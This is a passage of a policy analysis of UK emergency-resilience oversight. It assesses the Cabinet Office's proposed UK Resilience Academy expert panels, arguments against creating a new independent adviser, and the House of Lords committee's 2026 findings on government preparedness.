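The UK Resilience Academy, which trains people to deal with emergencies, would organise the panels on the Cabinet Office's instructions. Each panel would examine one whole-system risk from the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Its chair would come from outside government and have expertise in that risk. Members would read documents, interview officials, and send the Cabinet Office and the responsible department recommendations for improvement. The government would then publish the panel's conclusions and recommendations with an account of what it had done in response, leaving out classified material.

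This would be much better than advice given only in private. It would also have an advantage over a small permanent body, because an electrical engineer could lead the panel on blackouts and an epidemiologist the panel on pandemics.

A weakness, though, is that the panels examine only risks in the national assessment. Departments assess how likely each of these risks is to occur within two to five years. Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, in research excerpted in Ord's paper, criticised the assessment for excluding low-probability and emerging risks and paying too much attention to recent events. The government has since reformed it and published a separate analysis of 26 longer-term risks. An adviser with control of its own programme could still point out dangers missing from the national assessment.

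The Cabinet Office planned a pilot for the second half of 2025. It wanted the academy to begin convening panels before the end of that year and expected the panels to start work in April 2026. The pilot took place in December 2025. On 20 April 2026, Dan Jarvis, then security minister, answered an MP who had asked which plans the academy had scrutinised over the previous year. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), mentioned only the pilot, which he described as preparation for "launching the full programme".

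Three months later, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, used almost the same words. It listed the panels among things the government had "committed to convene" and did not name a chair or say which risk the pilot had covered. The government does not appear to have announced a chair or published any conclusions since. The panels may have started work unannounced, but then nobody outside government could tell how independent they were.

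The table compares the panels with the parts of the model that have mattered most for other advisers.

| Part of the model | What the government has promised | What remains weak |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None | Ministers can end the panels whenever they like |
| Appointments | An independent expert as chair, with other experts from outside government | No public rule on who chooses them or for how long |
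| Money | No separate budget announced, so presumably the Cabinet Office pays | The department under review could decide how much work a panel can afford |
| Access | Documents and interviews | No legal right to either |
| Publication | Conclusions and recommendations, subject to security | No deadline |
| Reply | An account of action taken | No deadline, and no requirement to give reasons for a refusal |
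| Follow-up | Updates in the yearly statement to Parliament | Ministers write the statement |

The last two promises could also allow late or incomplete answers. According to Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2025), a minister said the yearly statement would cover the government's response to the panels' findings. If the government made its statement every July, as it did in 2025, it could take eleven months to answer a panel that reported in August. Because the government promised an account of its actions, it could describe the recommendations it had carried out and say little about the rest.

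The National Infrastructure Commission's second assessment did not get a formal answer, even though the Commission's charter contained a stronger promise to respond. The replies to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation show that a convention can work without a legal duty, but the Reviewer's post has existed for decades and the law requires its reports to go to Parliament. The panels have no such tradition, so the first few replies to them will matter a great deal.

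### The case against a new body

An adviser would leave ministers responsible for policy and spending, as the government insists they must be. But having one could weaken that responsibility in practice, because a department might wait for the adviser to find its mistakes.

Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office, who had told the 2021 committee how much he wanted independent experts, made a related argument about local emergency planning to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee. He said that if the government created a separate local structure, "people would simply pass on their responsibilities" to it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the same committee that any work on resilience has to go through departments because they hold the legal powers (UK Parliament transcript).

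Both men have a good case against an agency that would take over preparedness. So does Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister by July 2026, who wanted to keep the work with people who know each sector instead of "having it on the side somewhere". But an adviser would check whether the departments responsible for running hospitals or restoring electricity were ready, without taking over their work. The government agrees that somebody outside should do these checks.

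The Cabinet Office had a stronger argument when it pointed to existing scrutiny by the National Audit Office, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee and the expert groups that challenge the national risk assessment. Five of these groups were running by July 2025. The National Audit Office has legal independence and experienced staff, and the Public Accounts Committee takes up its reports. Parliament could fund it to review every top-tier risk on a fixed cycle and make this a legal duty, which might be quicker than setting up another institution. Without such a duty, the office has to weigh extreme risks against every other public spending problem when it decides what to examine. It published its report on preparedness for Covid-19 after the pandemic had begun.

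The government also tests itself more thoroughly than before. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 kinds of emergency response and, for the first time, had a dedicated red team. The government says it is dealing with the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal.

Some of the government's critics have themselves found evidence of the duplication it worries about. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee counted dozens of committees, strategies, action plans and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, and found a lot of overlap. Another body could add to the confusion, and officials would have to supply it with documents as well as answer the auditors, expert groups and panels. The simplest way to avoid this would be for a statutory adviser to replace the panels and take over the expert groups, so that departments had fewer outside reviewers.

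Finally, ministers can set up panels without waiting for Parliament to pass an Act, but they had not used this advantage, as the panels had already missed their starting date. The temporary body the inquiry proposed could have been set up just as quickly, with a statute to follow.

### Parliament returns to the question

In July 2026 a peer on the government's side of the House of Lords renewed the call for a body "a bit like the Climate Change Committee", according to Westminster Brief. The peer wanted a new bill on defence readiness to require the government and other agencies to report regularly on their preparations. The independent body would judge whether progress was adequate and report to Parliament every year, and committees in both Houses would examine the results. The peer thus specified who in Parliament would use the adviser's work, a detail missing from most of the earlier proposals.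 The plan would still need a deadline for ministers to answer.

On 16 July Eagle told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that she "would not get too hung up on structures". She was open to changing them, but thought the present system was reasonably sound and insisted that ministers were "not complacent at all". The committee's report, *Are we ready?* (2026), published on 16 November, concluded that the government "appears complacent" and that the UK is underprepared. The peers complained that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, although a cyber-attack could cause a power cut, stop transport and empty the shops.

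The committee's leading recommendations would strengthen control inside government. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) recommends a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer with the rank of a department's most senior official. Ord and the earlier Lords committee both asked for a similar officer in 2021. Sir Oliver Letwin objected to a resilience ministry because its minister would lack the rank to get money from the Chancellor, and his objection would also apply to the proposed Cabinet minister.

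Other recommendations would make an outside adviser's job easier. The committee wanted a single national strategy within six months, with measurable objectives and regular tests of the plans, as well as regular stress tests across sectors. An adviser could judge progress against the objectives and use the test results as evidence. According to The National, the committee also called for the Prime Minister to make the annual statement on resilience. Senior Cabinet ministers gave the statement in 2023 and 2025. A statement from the Prime Minister would probably attract more attention, but the government would still be reporting on itself.

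According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*, the Cabinet Office said it would review the recommendations and pointed to existing work such as its "Be Ready" campaign, which encourages households to store food and water. Ministers will soon have a chance to reconsider the adviser as well, because they have asked for views on their review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the main law on emergency planning. Even if they still do not want a new body, they could amend that Act to give the panels a right to information and set a deadline for the government's reply.
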